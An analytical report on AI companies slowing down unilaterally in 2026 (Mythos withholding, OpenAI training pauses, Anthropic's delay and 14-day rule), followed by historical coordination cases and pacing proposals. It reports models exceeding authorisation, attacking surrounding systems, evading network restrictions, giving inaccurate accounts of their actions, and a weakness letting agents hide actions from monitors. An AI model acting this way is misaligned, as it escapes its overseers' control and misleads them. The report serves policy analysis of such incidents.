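An AI company can slow down without waiting for its rivals to copy its safety rules, either by keeping a finished model from the public or by putting off training the next one. Several have done this, and the effect depended heavily on what their rivals had ready.

### The chatbots of 2022

By the summer of 2022, at least two companies had a capable chatbot they were not selling. Google was holding back LaMDA, and Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude that spring and was using it for safety research. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November, and both companies opened chatbots to outside users within four months.

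Anthropic may have postponed the commercial race by a few months by not releasing Claude in mid-2022, since a public release could have alarmed Google as ChatGPT later did. But the delay could last only as long as OpenAI was willing to wait. Anthropic also lost the chance to launch the first popular chatbot. Few people outside the company knew about Claude, so other developers had no example to follow.

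### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release because it considered the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Big Technology's *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?* reports that roughly 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, got access through a programme called Project Glasswing. They were to use the model to repair important software before attackers had anything similar.

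Amodei disclosed in October that Anthropic first had models of this class in February. It made them generally available in June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyber misuse. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) describes a post in which Amodei wrote, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead."

Other companies caught up at different times. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 later in April, and the UK's AI Security Institute found that it did about as well as Mythos Preview on the institute's cyber tests. By October, according to Anthropic, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

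| Counting from | To GPT-5.5 | To Anthropic's general release | To GLM-5.3 nearly matching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February, when Anthropic first had the model | 2–3 months | 4 months | 8 months |
| 7 April, when it announced the model | 2–3 weeks | 2 months | 6 months |

An ordinary customer who wanted a model as capable as Mythos had to wait only until late April. A criminal probably had to wait longer, because OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 with safeguards, whereas anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to remove its safeguards. Defenders had about six months between the announcement of Mythos and the arrival of a comparable open-weight model. Anthropic could not have secured that time alone, because the delay also depended on OpenAI guarding GPT-5.5 and on Z.ai needing until autumn to catch up. Withholding Mythos may have slowed Z.ai a little by leaving less material for distillation.

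Anthropic may have given up less than Amodei suggests. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* (2026) argues that a shortage of computing power probably influenced the decision too. Anthropic had just barred subscribers from using Claude through some outside tools, and its chatbot had been unavailable for more than 1 per cent of the previous 90 days. If the company lacked the chips to serve a public Mythos, it lost fewer sales by restricting it. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz still accepts Anthropic's account of the danger. He reasons that a bluff would have quickly backfired, because the company had publicly identified many flaws and enlisted the biggest technology and security firms.

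The restriction was also imperfect. According to techtrenches.dev, a newsletter critical of Anthropic, an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day the company announced it.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI slowed down after its own agents attacked Hugging Face in July. It stopped research in which frontier models could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, its next model. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

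Engineers used the time to isolate research systems from the internet and from each other, and to extend the monitoring of models in training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no total. It estimates that monitoring requires about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. The company will continue to need that extra computing power long after the two-week pause.

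Astra began to reach customers in early September. In one test described in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and watched whether they would attack surrounding systems instead. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 per cent of runs and Astra in none. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the AI Security Institute, using different simulations, found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks. So OpenAI's own tests are weak evidence that the delay had made the model safe.

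On 20 September, just over three weeks after the large run restarted, a research model in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot, despite the August repairs. OpenAI's monitors raised an alarm after 15 minutes, but staff took about another two and a half hours to stop the run. The August rules required staff to pause an activity if they could not dismiss a top-priority alert about it within 30 minutes.

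OpenAI then paused training and tool use for its most capable models. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems and fixed the flaws they found. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

Around the same time, OpenAI shelved a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In internal tests, the model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Mint, OpenAI had to choose between making a model more persistent at hard tasks and keeping it within its limits. Users value persistence,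 so the company gave up something it could have sold.

The table sets OpenAI's restraint beside what other developers did that autumn.

| 2026 | OpenAI | Other developers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 September to 1 October | Pauses training of its most capable models | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September |
| October | Does not release GPT-6.1 Astra | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 nearly matches Mythos at cyber exploits, according to Anthropic |
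| November | Has Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 on release by late in the month | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November; Google's Gemini Neon wins praise from users |

Mowshowitz wrote in late November that feedback on Gemini Neon had been remarkably positive. He quoted one user who said it solved problems that no other model could, including Anthropic's newest. OpenAI's customers, meanwhile, had waited less than two months past the planned launch for a newer Astra.

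None of these releases shows a rival taking advantage of the pause. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 three days before OpenAI disclosed the incident, and no company can train a frontier model from scratch in 11 days. The more realistic danger is that a rival releases a finished model early or wins customers who would have chosen the withheld product. OpenAI's pauses were probably too short, and its next release came too soon, for either effect to be visible.

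Anthropic also slowed down that summer, but in response to its own incidents. After Claude took unauthorised actions during tests, the company paused some training, moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and required each team to meet security criteria before returning to its old job. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that "neither is stopping". The two largest pauses of the summer therefore overlapped, though neither company had agreed to match the other.

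### Anthropic's delay and the 14-day wait

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pre-training of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, though it had kept updating Mythos and Fable.

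Anthropic is using the delay mainly for security and alignment, the work of making models behave as people intend. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that dozens of technical staff had already moved to such projects and that more than 100 others were following, including senior team leaders. The company had set up restricted computing clusters that make its models harder to steal and had fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems.

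Amodei considers six weeks a substantial concession, since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is nearly as long as a company typically stays at the top of Epoch AI's record, so a company that pauses could miss one turn in the lead. The progress lost to a delay may also be growing. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). If pre-training contributes at that pace, a six-week delay now gives up as much progress as a twelve-week delay did in late 2025. However, smaller-scale research has continued, and Amodei acknowledges that it will make up for part of the delay (UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence*, 2026).

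No competitor is known to have matched the delay. Hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, but they did not announce a delay of their own.

Anthropic also adopted a rule for recursive self-improvement. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model in research meant to make later models more capable. Work on alignment and security is exempt. Amodei calls the rule an experiment, and he wants the law to require a much longer waiting period.

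How much the rule slows research depends on how much better the new model is at research. Researchers can keep using the previous model during the 14 days. If the new model would make their work 10 per cent faster, they lose a little over one day of progress by waiting, and if it would make their work twice as fast, they lose a week. The delay is therefore very small while each model is only slightly more useful than the last, and larger when the loop is accelerating sharply, which is when evaluators would most need the time. Two weeks may still be too short to find a well-hidden fault in a new model.

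### Can anyone tell that a company has slowed down?

Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and the newsletter techtrenches.dev objects that nobody outside will see the day pre-training starts either. The company alone decides when its security is good enough. The newsletter accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its stock listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. But investors needed to know only that there was a delay. The prospectus does not show whether the original date was realistic or whether the model would have been ready to train by then.

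OpenAI's pauses raise the same difficulty, because a company that wants to resume training is poorly placed to decide alone when it may. During a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In August, OpenAI judged it safe to resume its largest training run, but it had to pause again within a month.

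Amodei's position partly supports the critics. He argues that self-regulation by large technology companies is not a complete solution, and that only a law can make everyone comply. He also suggests that an embedded evaluator could judge which research the 14-day rule covers. That would answer part of the objection if Anthropic let evaluators see which jobs used the new model and publish their findings. Anthropic has not announced that anyone will check whether it follows the 14-day rule.

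Critics also point out that Anthropic kept releasing products. It released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay on pacing, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks before he announced the delay. These releases are consistent with a real delay, since companies sell models they pre-trained months earlier, but they show that Anthropic chose a form of restraint that left its current sales largely unaffected. Any commercial cost would come in 2027, when the next generation arrives late, and will be hard to separate from everything else that affects sales.

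The suspicion about motives predates Anthropic. In 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei then led research, at first withheld its GPT-2 model as potentially dangerous, but the model turned out to be harmless. Big Technology asks whether "most dangerous" has become a way of signalling "most powerful". The timing of Anthropic's delay added to the doubt. The company listed its shares on 19 November, raising $81 billion, and announced the delay eleven days later. The shares rose 15.9 per cent that day.

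Techtrenches.dev concedes that it cannot tell how much of the rise the essay caused, because a major stock index was adding the company that day and funds that track the index had to buy the stock. It also argues that Anthropic's warnings keep coming out close to product launches and financing events. But a company that releases a model every few weeks will publish almost everything close to a launch, so the pattern is weak evidence of planning.

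Amodei replies that restraint has repeatedly cost the company money. In the October post he listed nine such decisions, including delaying Mythos, refusing business from firms under Chinese control, and adopting biological safeguards so strict that rivals use them as a selling point against Anthropic. He was answering Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had made his own list. *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Calvin's list included enormous orders for computing power, a team designing the company's own chips, and the growing share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads. Both lists can be accurate, because a company can forgo revenue on some decisions and still speed up overall. METR's estimate suggests that Anthropic has sped up.

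Six weeks of security work has the same technical value whether Anthropic's motive was safety or a higher share price. If investors reward restraint, other companies gain a reason to copy it, as in Amodei's "race to the top." But investors can see only the announcement, so a company could earn the same reward for a delay it had planned anyway.

### What would have happened without the restraint

Nobody can work out from the dates above how many attacks Anthropic prevented by holding Mythos back, because nobody can observe a 2026 in which it sold the model in February. Anthropic would have needed some weeks for testing and preparation anyway, so its restraint probably accounts for less than the full four months. OpenAI might also have released GPT-5.5 sooner if a public Mythos had been taking its customers.

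If OpenAI had not paused, there might have been another serious attack that year, or the company might only have had the same models a few weeks earlier. Anthropic, a similar company, does not provide a comparison with normal operations because it was slowing down at the same time for similar reasons.

Project Glasswing offers a better opportunity because researchers could compare how quickly its partners and similar companies without access repaired serious flaws, and how many successful attacks each group suffered afterwards. The comparison would need to account for the partners being large and unusually well defended to begin with, but it would still be better evidence of the benefit of those months than a chief executive's recollection.

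### Closing down as a signal

Some critics argue that a frontier company should shut down instead of making short delays, and announce that it considers the technology too dangerous to build. They say governments might ignore another essay about risk, but would find it much harder to ignore a company worth over a trillion dollars giving up its business. Rivals that say they would slow down if others did would also see that one competitor was willing to stop.

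The argument is that a company must give something up to prove its concern. Anyone can claim to be worried, and a six-week delay followed by a rise in the share price is little proof. A shutdown would be convincing because no company would do that for publicity. Leaving quietly, as Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, would not be enough.

The usual argument against shutting down a careful AI company is that less careful firms would take the lead. Amodei, who worries about authoritarian states in particular, adds that AI's benefits are too great to abandon. The short gaps between companies strengthen this argument in one respect, since a shutdown would directly delay AI development very little. But if competitors can replace a careful company so quickly, its products also do little to keep careless companies' products off the market. The world would lose the company's safety research, its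 influence on rivals and its voice in debates over legislation, and these losses have to be weighed against the effect of the signal a shutdown would send.

It is very uncertain how others would react if a company shut itself down. Many people might conclude that it was failing financially or feared a lawsuit. In *Anthropic's Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History*, a short story about a unilateral halt, investors flee because they can't tell why the company stopped or whether others will follow. Governments might respond with strict rules, or they might pay the remaining companies to fill the gap. A company can also shut down only once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms stay slow because their rivals could start racing again, and a company that has closed no longer poses that threat.

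In a less drastic version, the company would stay open but stop building more capable models. It could spend its money on safety research and on persuading governments and rivals to agree to limits, using its existing models and any model access that other companies were willing to sell. This would preserve more of its expertise, and the sacrifice would still signal that it was serious, though less strongly because the decision would be easier to reverse. The company's influence would probably fade as its models aged, so it would have perhaps a year or two to secure an agreement.

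## Coordination tried in other technologies

A company that stopped building stronger AI models in order to press for an agreement would need to know what makes such agreements last. Biologists, chemical companies and nuclear operators have each tried to coordinate among themselves to limit the dangers of their technology, with very different results.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making what they called recombinant DNA. Some feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus could escape from a laboratory and infect people. Paul Berg of Stanford University had already postponed an experiment that would have made such a bacterium. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, he gathered seven scientists in April 1974 to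 write an open letter asking colleagues to wait until an international conference had assessed the hazards.

The letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, appeared in Science that July. It called for a moratorium on only the experiments that seemed most dangerous. Time's *Doomsday* describes these as work with animal tumour viruses and work that could make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine reports that everyone observed the moratorium.

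An earlier appeal failed. In 1939 a few physicists asked their colleagues to stop publishing atomic data so that Germany couldn't use it, but French physicists published their fission measurements anyway.

The biologists' moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, for talks that The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar* calls contentious and gruelling. They agreed that most of the work could resume if researchers matched their precautions to the danger. Researchers would contain the work physically, in sealed cabinets and laboratories, and biologically, by using bacteria too weak to survive outside. A few experiments had to wait for better containment. The US National Academy of Sciences approved the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) that May.

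In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, turned these principles into detailed guidelines. Researchers who broke them could lose their grants. The guidelines did not bind private companies, because they took no NIH money, but companies generally said they would comply.

Nobody inspected laboratories during the moratorium. But few laboratories could do the experiments in 1974, their staff mostly knew each other, and scientists gained little from results they couldn't publish. Colleagues could still miss a breach. In 1977, researchers in San Francisco working on the insulin gene used a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified, and most other scientists heard about it only months later. So although everyone is said to have observed the moratorium, we know only that nobody found a violation.

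Researchers also gave up little by observing the moratorium. No company had a product to sell, and everyone lost the same few months, so nobody fell behind their competitors. NIH began relaxing its rules in 1978 because the danger seemed smaller than scientists had feared. The case is good evidence that competing researchers can stop together for a short time, but it can't show that stopping prevented an accident.

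### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorine from CFCs was destroying the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont was the largest producer of CFCs. According to Smith (1998), it held half of the American market and 27 per cent of the world market in 1985, although CFCs made up only 2 per cent of its sales.

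In newspaper advertisements and before Congress, DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed that they endangered health. Meanwhile, it argued that the evidence was too weak to justify regulation.

DuPont's customers acted on CFCs before it did. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using them in aerosols, and other consumer companies followed. The US government banned most aerosol uses in 1978, but European governments did not. In *There's Money in the Air*, Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) report an estimate that American producers lost 20 per cent of the global market as a result. By the mid-1980s, growing use in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than offset the earlier fall in CFC use.

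DuPont then helped form an industry group to resist further controls, and argued that any new limits should apply worldwide. It also stopped funding research on substitutes, because customers would not pay more for them while CFCs remained legal. If DuPont had kept its promise alone in 1980, competitors with idle factories could have supplied many of its customers, so the argument that others would make CFCs anyway was largely true.

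In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next year DuPont's scientists calculated that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss, and in September 1986 the company announced its support for worldwide limits. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont also saw a business opportunity, and they describe such alliances between companies and environmentalists as coalitions of "the green and the greedy". CFCs had become barely profitable, while substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much and few companies could make them. But customers would buy the substitutes only if governments restricted CFCs everywhere.

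### Whether the company led or followed

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to cut CFC production by half over about a decade. DuPont supported the treaty but opposed going further. *Du Pont*, a Greenpeace paper hostile to the company, quotes a letter of 4 March 1988 in which DuPont's chairman told US senators that the science did not call for dramatic cuts. Later that month an international panel reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out the most damaging CFCs. The Los Angeles Times article *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* called this a dramatic reversal.

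A manager at ICI, a rival British chemical company, was less impressed, saying it had been clear for some time that these CFCs would eventually disappear. Inside DuPont, the vice-president for external affairs had argued that if the company did not announce its withdrawal, another producer would announce its own first and take the credit. Companies can evidently compete to look responsible, but here they did so after governments had already agreed to limit CFCs.

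DuPont's spending is better evidence than its announcements. According to Smith, the company claimed from 1986 that it could develop CFC substitutes, but its spending on that research, relative to sales, was less than half the company-wide average. It reached the average only in 1988, after the treaty had guaranteed a market for substitutes. DuPont was still making CFCs in 1995, and said that customers and the US government had asked it to.

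So DuPont spent money and gave up a product only after the 1987 treaty. But it did help make the treaty possible, since governments might not have signed without an assurance from producers that substitutes were feasible. It also acted before the London amendments of 1990, in which governments agreed to end all CFC production by 2000. Falkner (2005) considers these amendments more important than the original treaty, because the treaty was only a partial solution, and credits business with a key role in them. American CFC production had fallen by 62 per cent by 1994, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Deep-Sixing CFCs*.

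### How trade limits made joining pay

The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs between members and non-members. A country that stayed out of the treaty would still have benefited from a healthier ozone layer, and without the restrictions it could also have taken over CFC production from countries that joined. Gorecki (2019), explaining the work of the economist Scott Barrett, writes that the restrictions turned the treaty into a coordination agreement, in which each country's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do.

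As an invented example, suppose eleven countries can each cut production at a cost of 5, and each cut brings a benefit of 2 to every country, including the one that makes it. A cut is worth 22 to the group, but the country that makes it has a net loss of 3. Now suppose that members and non-members can't trade with each other, so each country loses 1 for every country on the other side.

| Other countries in the treaty | Join, free trade | Stay out, free trade | Join, trade limits | Stay out, trade limits |
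|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 | −13 | 0 |
| 5 | 7 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| 6 | 9 | 12 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 11 | 14 | 8 | 7 |
| 10 | 17 | 20 | 17 | 10 |

With free trade, a country is always better off by 3 if it stays out. With trade limits, it is better off joining once seven others have joined. In general, with *N* countries, a cost of *c*, a benefit of *b* and a trade loss of *g* per country, a country is better off joining when the number of other members exceeds (*N* − 1)/2 + (*c* − *b*)/(2*g*), which is 6.5 here. A larger trade loss lowers this threshold, but never below half of the other countries.

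Trade limits therefore create two stable outcomes, one in which everybody joins and one in which nobody does. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) conclude in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* that tying trade to a shared benefit produces a coordination game at best, so somebody still has to bring in enough members to pass the threshold. The Montreal negotiators dealt with this by delaying the treaty's start until countries responsible for two thirds of world consumption had ratified it. Every country has since joined. The Kigali Amendment, which limits the greenhouse gases that replaced CFCs, also combines a trade measure with a participation threshold, as the Institute of Directors' *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures* explains.

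Developing countries had caused little of the damage, and their use of CFCs was growing quickly. A threat alone would not persuade them, so in London the richer countries agreed to pay into a fund that would help them switch away from CFCs.

The treaty also has an unusual advantage in detecting cheating, because scientists can sample the air to check the total production that governments report. In 2019 researchers traced an unexplained rise in one banned CFC to eastern China, and emissions from there later fell.

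In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) contrasts the Montreal Protocol with the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. He argues that an effective climate treaty has to attract members, make them comply and require large cuts, and that Kyoto did none of these. The United States stayed out, and Canada's emissions in 2005 were about 30 per cent above its limit, but neither country was punished.

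A credible threat may never have to be carried out. In 2002 the United States imposed steel tariffs that broke world trade rules. The European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as Florida citrus, and President Bush withdrew the steel tariffs before the European ones began. But trade limits also hurt the countries that impose them, and Barrett doubts that governments would carry out a severe threat over climate change. It would also be difficult to work out the emissions behind every imported product. CFCs were easier because they were a few identifiable chemicals from a few large producers.

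### Chemical companies that assessed themselves

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole chemical industry, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of it fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Nash observes that trade associations tend to write environmental codes in industries that people don't trust. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association launched such a programme, Responsible Care, and required its roughly 180 member companies to adopt it.

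The programme recommended more than 100 practices but set no limits on pollution. A company might have to reduce its waste, for example, but it decided by how much. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. No outsider checked the assessments, and the association had never expelled a company for falling short. Competition law also limits how far an industry association can punish its members.

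*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members became cleaner. It used companies' mandatory reports to the US government on toxic chemical releases, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. The study weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, a common solvent. It compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

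Companies that joined were larger, better known and dirtier than expected. From 1990 they improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The difference was statistically significant but modest, about a ninth of the usual spread in companies' yearly changes. It was no longer significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself at different times. Few companies joined or left in those years, so this comparison had little data on the effect of membership. King and Lenox call the finding of slower improvement "weakly supported".

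Another of their tests is more convincing because it includes the years before the programme. After 1990, the yearly rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while the members' rate rose by about 2. This gap remained significant when they compared each company with itself. One possible reason is that Responsible Care drew public attention to companies outside it.

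Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The data also leave out accidents and emergency planning, which the programme covered too. Toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so members were improving, but no faster than non-members. The study gives no evidence that the programme made its members cleaner, though I would not conclude that it made anyone pollute more.

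Economists had predicted this kind of failure. A company with a poor record has the most to gain from a respectable label, and once it has the label, it has less reason to spend money on improving. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds that companies outside a programme can free-ride, since they also benefit if it improves the industry's reputation.

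The association later changed the programme. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative replied that the association had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King gives his research with Lenox some of the credit for reform, though he is not a neutral judge of its influence.

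### Nuclear operators who inspected each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect one another. Reason's *Insuring Nuclear Safety* gives its early budget as $11 million a year.

The operators of American nuclear plants had a direct interest in each other's safety. If an accident costs more than a plant's own insurance covers, American law requires the owners of all the other reactors to contribute. A second serious accident might also have turned the public against nuclear power altogether. The title of Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* refers to this shared danger.

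INPO sent teams of inspectors to every plant. Devanney, who writes an outspoken newsletter on nuclear power, says they were experienced plant operators who knew where to look for problems. Membership was voluntary in theory, but he writes that a plant outside INPO would have found it nearly impossible to get insurance. He has a low opinion of the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and gives the industry most of the credit.

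Rees also considers INPO a success, but he attributes part of it to the NRC, which he calls a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO twice passed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which ordered one shutdown. Reason's article proposed abolishing the NRC and leaving safety standards to insurers and bodies like INPO. If Rees is right, abolishing the NRC would have removed much of the reason operators listened to INPO's inspectors.

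The operators also had less reason to compromise on safety than companies racing each other. Most were regional monopolies with government-regulated prices, so a company that closed a reactor for repairs did not lose customers to a less careful one.

It is hard to establish how much safer INPO made the plants. Every operator joined, so there are no non-members for comparison, and the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. INPO keeps its plant assessments confidential, which may encourage operators to be frank but prevents outsiders from testing its claims. In *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), the watchdog group POGO counted 76 high-priority safety improvements still missing from at least 62 plants. POGO blamed the NRC, but INPO had been inspecting the same plants for more than fifteen years.

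### The conditions that recur

| Case | Who had to agree | Who could check | Cost of staying out or cheating | Evidence on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | A few laboratories, later all NIH-funded researchers | Colleagues, later NIH | Disapproval, later loss of grants | Historical accounts |
| CFCs | Governments, with fewer than six major producers | Governments' reports and air samples | No CFC trade with members | Measured fall in production, historical accounts of the causes |
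| Responsible Care | About 180 companies | Each company itself | Expulsion, never used | Statistical comparison with non-members |
| INPO | The owners of American nuclear plants | Visiting operators and the NRC | Loss of insurance, possible shutdown | Historical accounts |

Having few participants makes coordination easier but doesn't guarantee it. From 1974 to 1986, a handful of companies dominated CFC production and resisted further controls. The Baruch Plan failed even though only two governments really had to agree.

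Unlike Responsible Care, INPO and the Montreal Protocol had someone other than the participant check compliance, and backed those checks with a penalty. In both cases the penalty came from governments, insurers or a regulator rather than from competitors. The biologists managed without a penalty, but only for seven months, and NIH then enforced limits through its control of grants. These cases give little support to the idea that companies can keep up a costly agreement for years by themselves.

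The participants also gave up less by holding back than they would have in a race for a single prize. The biologists waited together, DuPont had a more profitable product to sell, and nuclear operators barely competed. AI companies that agreed to slow down might have none of these advantages.

Of these cases, Berg and DuPont come closest to a single leader. Postponing his own experiment removed very little of the danger, since other laboratories could have done similar work. Berg had more effect by persuading them to stop too. DuPont had blocked controls on CFCs for years, so its decision to support them mattered to governments even though competitors could have replaced its CFCs. Both leaders did more by influencing an agreement than through their own restraint.

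Only the Responsible Care study compares participants with similar companies that stayed out, and it is also the least favorable of the four accounts. The other three may be right, but they cover cases that were already famous as successes. INPO's effect might also look smaller if someone had measured it as carefully.

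## Agreements among AI companies and national laws

The oldest promise of this kind in AI, in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, is narrower than the biologists' 1974 request that every laboratory stop at once. It commits only OpenAI, which promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. The companies would settle the details case by case.

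There is no public sign that OpenAI has ever acted on this assist clause. Felstead (2026) points out in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the Charter doesn't define a safety-conscious project or specify when one is close to success. Without measurable criteria, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has kept its promise.

The clause also suits a race in which one company is far ahead, which has not been true of AI since GPT-4. If a rival had a 60 per cent chance of success within two years and OpenAI was three months behind it, OpenAI's own chance would be nearly as good, so it could reasonably deny that the rival was about to get there first. A company that trusts itself more than its rivals, as in the Saviour's Trap, will also rarely judge one of them safe enough to help.

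### The pacing proposals of 2026

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023) suggested that the leading developers could agree to cap how much frontier capability grows each year, with a new organisation to back the agreement. Interest in such limits revived in 2026. Employees of AI companies published a letter on pacing the frontier in July, and Amodei linked to it in his own proposal in September.

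Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when AI models could not act as agents or seriously deceive anyone. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways researchers can study, so he expects an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. In the simple race models, the case for delay depended on whether safety researchers could use the extra time, and Amodei thinks they now can.

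He proposed three steps. Companies would let evaluators work inside them, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic could take only the first step on its own.

In November he turned to legislation, with five principles that Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* and InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) summarise:

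1. Companies would assess the risks before training a model or using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
3. Every frontier company would have embedded evaluators.
4. A much more capable new model could not help to improve later models for 60 to 90 days.
5. The government could block training or deployment when a model's capabilities passed set thresholds and safeguards had not kept up.

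Much of the second principle was already in a framework that Anthropic published in June. According to *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* in The Decoder, the tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and Amodei used the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, as his example to follow.

The waiting period is the most original of the five. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. To see how much it might slow recursive self-improvement, suppose researchers need 120 days to build the next model, and each new model, once they are allowed to use it, makes them 1.5 times as fast as the last one did.

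| Waiting period | Day on which the fifth new model is ready | Days spent building the fifth model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 313 | 24 |
| 14 days (Anthropic's own rule) | 331 | 28 |
| 60 days | 384 | 38 |
| 90 days | 413 | 47 |

A 90-day wait delays the fifth model by 100 days, which is a substantial gain for safety research. But the company still builds that model in 47 days, compared with 120 for the first, so progress keeps accelerating. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI objects in Common Dreams that nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from speeding up dramatically. Amodei would let a qualified agency extend the wait, and in the example the agency would have to keep extending it to hold the pace steady.

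A company might also avoid the rule by making five small improvements instead of one large one. The rule, as translated in Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*, covers models with significantly greater capabilities, so the company could claim that none of the five improvements was significant. To prevent this, regulators would need to compare each new model with the last one that had completed its wait.

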